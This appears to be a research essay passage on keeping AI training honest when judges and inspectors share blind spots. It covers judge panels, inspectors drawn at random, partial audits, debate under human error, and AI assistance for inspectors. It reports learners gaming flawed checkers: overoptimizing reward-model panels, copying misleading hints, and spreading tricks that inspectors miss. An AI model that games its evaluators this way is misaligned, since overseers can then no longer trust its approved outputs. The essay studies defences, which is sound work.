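Averaging across judges therefore lowers the limit, while searching through more answers raises it slowly. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of judges is worth only two independent judges. Such a panel choosing among 1,024 answers has the same limit as a single judge choosing among 32.

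The judges' scores cannot show how large their shared error is. If an answer were one point worse and every judge overrated it by one more point, the scores would be the same. Disagreement between judges therefore measures only the errors they don't share, and judges who all agree may all be wrong. An outside check can expose shared error, but Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in the check looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. Two outside checks with unrelated errors would solve this.

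In a test on school mathematics, a panel of five judges whose scores were averaged picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did, and none of the more complex weightings clearly beat the plain average. But the panel picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although one was available for 37%. The theory also does not cover full training, in which the learner keeps changing in response to the scores.

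Earlier work trained learners against panels of reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed using the lowest score in the panel, which prevents exploitation as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the output. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that this condition could fail because all the reward models favoured the same features. After training on a panel's scores, summaries shared twice as much text with the original document, and every model in the panel rated them highly.

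### Drawing inspectors at random

A developer who can't afford a panel could draw one inspector at random for each output. Suppose a fraction *f* of the inspectors never notice a trick and the rest always do. The trick then wins approval at a rate of *f*, instead of every time as it would if one inspector who misses it checked every output. By the break-even condition, it spreads only if *f* exceeds the learner's honest success rate. A learner that solves 30% of problems honestly would drop a trick that fools one inspector in ten but could adopt one that fools four in ten. Random drawing doesn't help when all the inspectors share the blind spot, because *f* is then 1.

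The developer has to draw a new inspector from the pool for each output. If one inspector handles a whole training run, the learner can adapt to that person and keep the habit when the next inspector takes over. Recording only majority verdicts would also lose the benefit of a varied pool, because a trick that fools six inspectors in ten would then pass every time.

### A true checker on some of the steps

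In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one on some of the training steps. Where the faulty checker had caused a plateau, using the perfect checker on one step in ten largely repaired the damage, and training looked more like a delayed clean run. The same proportion only slightly slowed a collapse, but using the perfect checker on half the steps prevented it. Over 500 steps of 256 answers each, one step in ten requires 12,800 verdicts from the perfect checker, and half the steps requires 64,000.

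In most cases the models kept the trigger behaviour and learned to combine it with correct working, which satisfied both checkers. The faulty checker then approved everything, so the models learned only from the training steps scored by the accurate checker. If the same happened with human inspectors, a developer might get correct answers that still contained whatever flattery or padding the inspectors liked.

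### Correcting the training with audits

Moya and colleagues make more direct use of true verdicts. In their method, an audit reveals whether an answer that the inspector approved is really correct. The obvious next step is to adjust the model's parameters so that the audited errors become less likely. Correct answers depend on the same parameters, however, and may become rarer too. The method therefore removes any part of the adjustment that would change how fast total approval is growing. Writing *h* for the probability of an accepted error, as before, the correction is

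−λ · *P*(∇*h*),

where ∇*h* is the direction in which accepted errors increase fastest, *P* removes the part of it that affects approval, and λ now sets the strength of the correction. Approved answers are either correct or accepted errors. If the correction lowers the probability of accepted errors without affecting total approval, it must raise the probability of correct answers by the same amount.

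The guarantee has demanding conditions. The inspector must never reject a correct answer, the audits must cover every accepted error the learner produces, and the correction must stay effective throughout training. The share of accepted errors among approved answers at time *t* is then at most

*q*₀ · *e*^(−κ*t*) + (*D*/4κ) · (1 − *e*^(−κ*t*)),

where *q*₀ is the initial share, κ is the effective strength of the correction and *D* is the strongest pressure towards accepted errors during training. The first term shrinks as training continues. The second grows towards *D*/4κ, so some errors may remain unless the correction is much stronger than the pressure.

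Auditing only some answers can be enough if correcting the audited errors also reduces the others. A developer can do this by choosing answers at random and giving more weight to errors in answers that were less likely to be chosen. The correction is noisy when very few answers are audited, and the method isn't guaranteed to reduce a kind of error that has no chance of being audited.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that had to replace digits according to a rule. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for its last two digits. Ordinary training taught the model to copy the hint. By the end, the checker approved 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% of answers were correct when every approved answer was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter of them were. Auditing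 half the answers also raised correctness. These results are excellent, but the test covered only one known trick and used an auditor who was always right.

### When the auditor is also human

A program could provide the correct answers for sums and digits, but a person would usually audit a legal summary or a business plan. If that person shares the inspector's blind spot, they will label the errors it hides as correct, and the correction will miss them.

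A human auditor therefore needs some advantage over the inspector. More time, access to the full document, or the chance to see how the advice turned out may be enough. US tax examiners found about five times as much unreported business income once they checked the companies' books. Because audits can be rare, each one can be thorough. If an inspector spends three minutes on each output, a developer could have one output in twenty audited for an hour and only double the total reading time. Recchia and colleagues also suggest training models to imitate how the most successful human judges work.

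Statistics can't replace this advantage. If the approval rate equals β plus *J* times the true share of correct answers, anyone who knows β and *J* can calculate that share from the approval rate. For example, if a judge approves 78% of answers, with β at 0.3 and *J* at 0.6, then 80% are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) studies this correction for AI judges, using human labels to estimate the error rates. Its main analysis treats the labels as the truth, so a fault the labellers couldn't see would stay hidden. The method needed fewer human labels than checking a random sample directly in only 6 of 56 pairings of models on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images.

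### Arguments that survive some human error

Another approach allows for unknown human errors. In debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems, one system argues for a claim, another argues against it, and people answer the small questions on which the argument finally rests. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, though nobody knows which. The opponent may therefore change the human answers to any set of questions up to that share, and the claim's defender can win only with an argument that still holds after the changes. Random errors don't require this rule because asking enough times averages them out.

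The share of questions that people get wrong, ε, depends on which questions they are asked. People may err on 1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer towards strange questions on which people are nearly always wrong. UK AISI raises this problem itself and doesn't claim to have solved it.

One reader asked how to measure ε without true answers to compare with the human ones. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers, and that developers could otherwise raise ε until the method stopped being useful, then lower it a little. The second procedure finds how much error the method can tolerate, which may be less than people actually make. The reader also worried that the questions relevant to any one claim are such a small share of all questions that the opponent could rewrite every one of them, so that true claims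 would lose as well.

The later proposal *Can we trust the judge?* describes training one debater to attack while the other stays fixed, so that it learns to expose flaws a human judge might miss. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate still has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Correlation is also the reason nine judges are worth only two independent votes.

### AI help for human inspectors

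An AI assistant can give an inspector new information, but it can also pass on its mistakes. Jain and colleagues compared several forms of help on the 280 sentences about which their AI fact-checker was least confident. People were right on 69.3% of these without help and on 73.3% when they saw the search results and quotations the AI had selected. This evidence helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when the verdict was wrong. Showing the verdict with the AI's reasoning helped more when the AI was right but made people significantly worse when it was wrong, so overall accuracy didn't clearly improve.

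In a later round, the raters were more practised and scored 82.7% on the full set without help, up from 75.1%. The evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy. Raters may need different help as they gain experience.

Help from a single source can also make inspectors' judgments more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper on the basis of a shared AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Anchoring on the critique would produce this pattern, but four ratings are weak evidence. Breast screening offers somewhat better evidence. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists found 84.3% of cancers as first readers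 and an AI found 83.6%. After a human second reader made the final decision, the share rose to 90.7% when the first reader was a radiologist and 85.2% when it was the AI. The second reader added much less after the AI, although with so few cancers chance may explain part of the difference.

People and AI can also divide the work. The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. When people with access to its evidence decided the 280 sentences it was least certain about by majority vote, combined accuracy rose to 91.3%, higher than either achieved alone. These figures imply that about 168 errors remained, about 125 of them in sentences that no person checked because the AI had been confident. Also sending people a random sample of the confident verdicts would give them a chance to find such errors.
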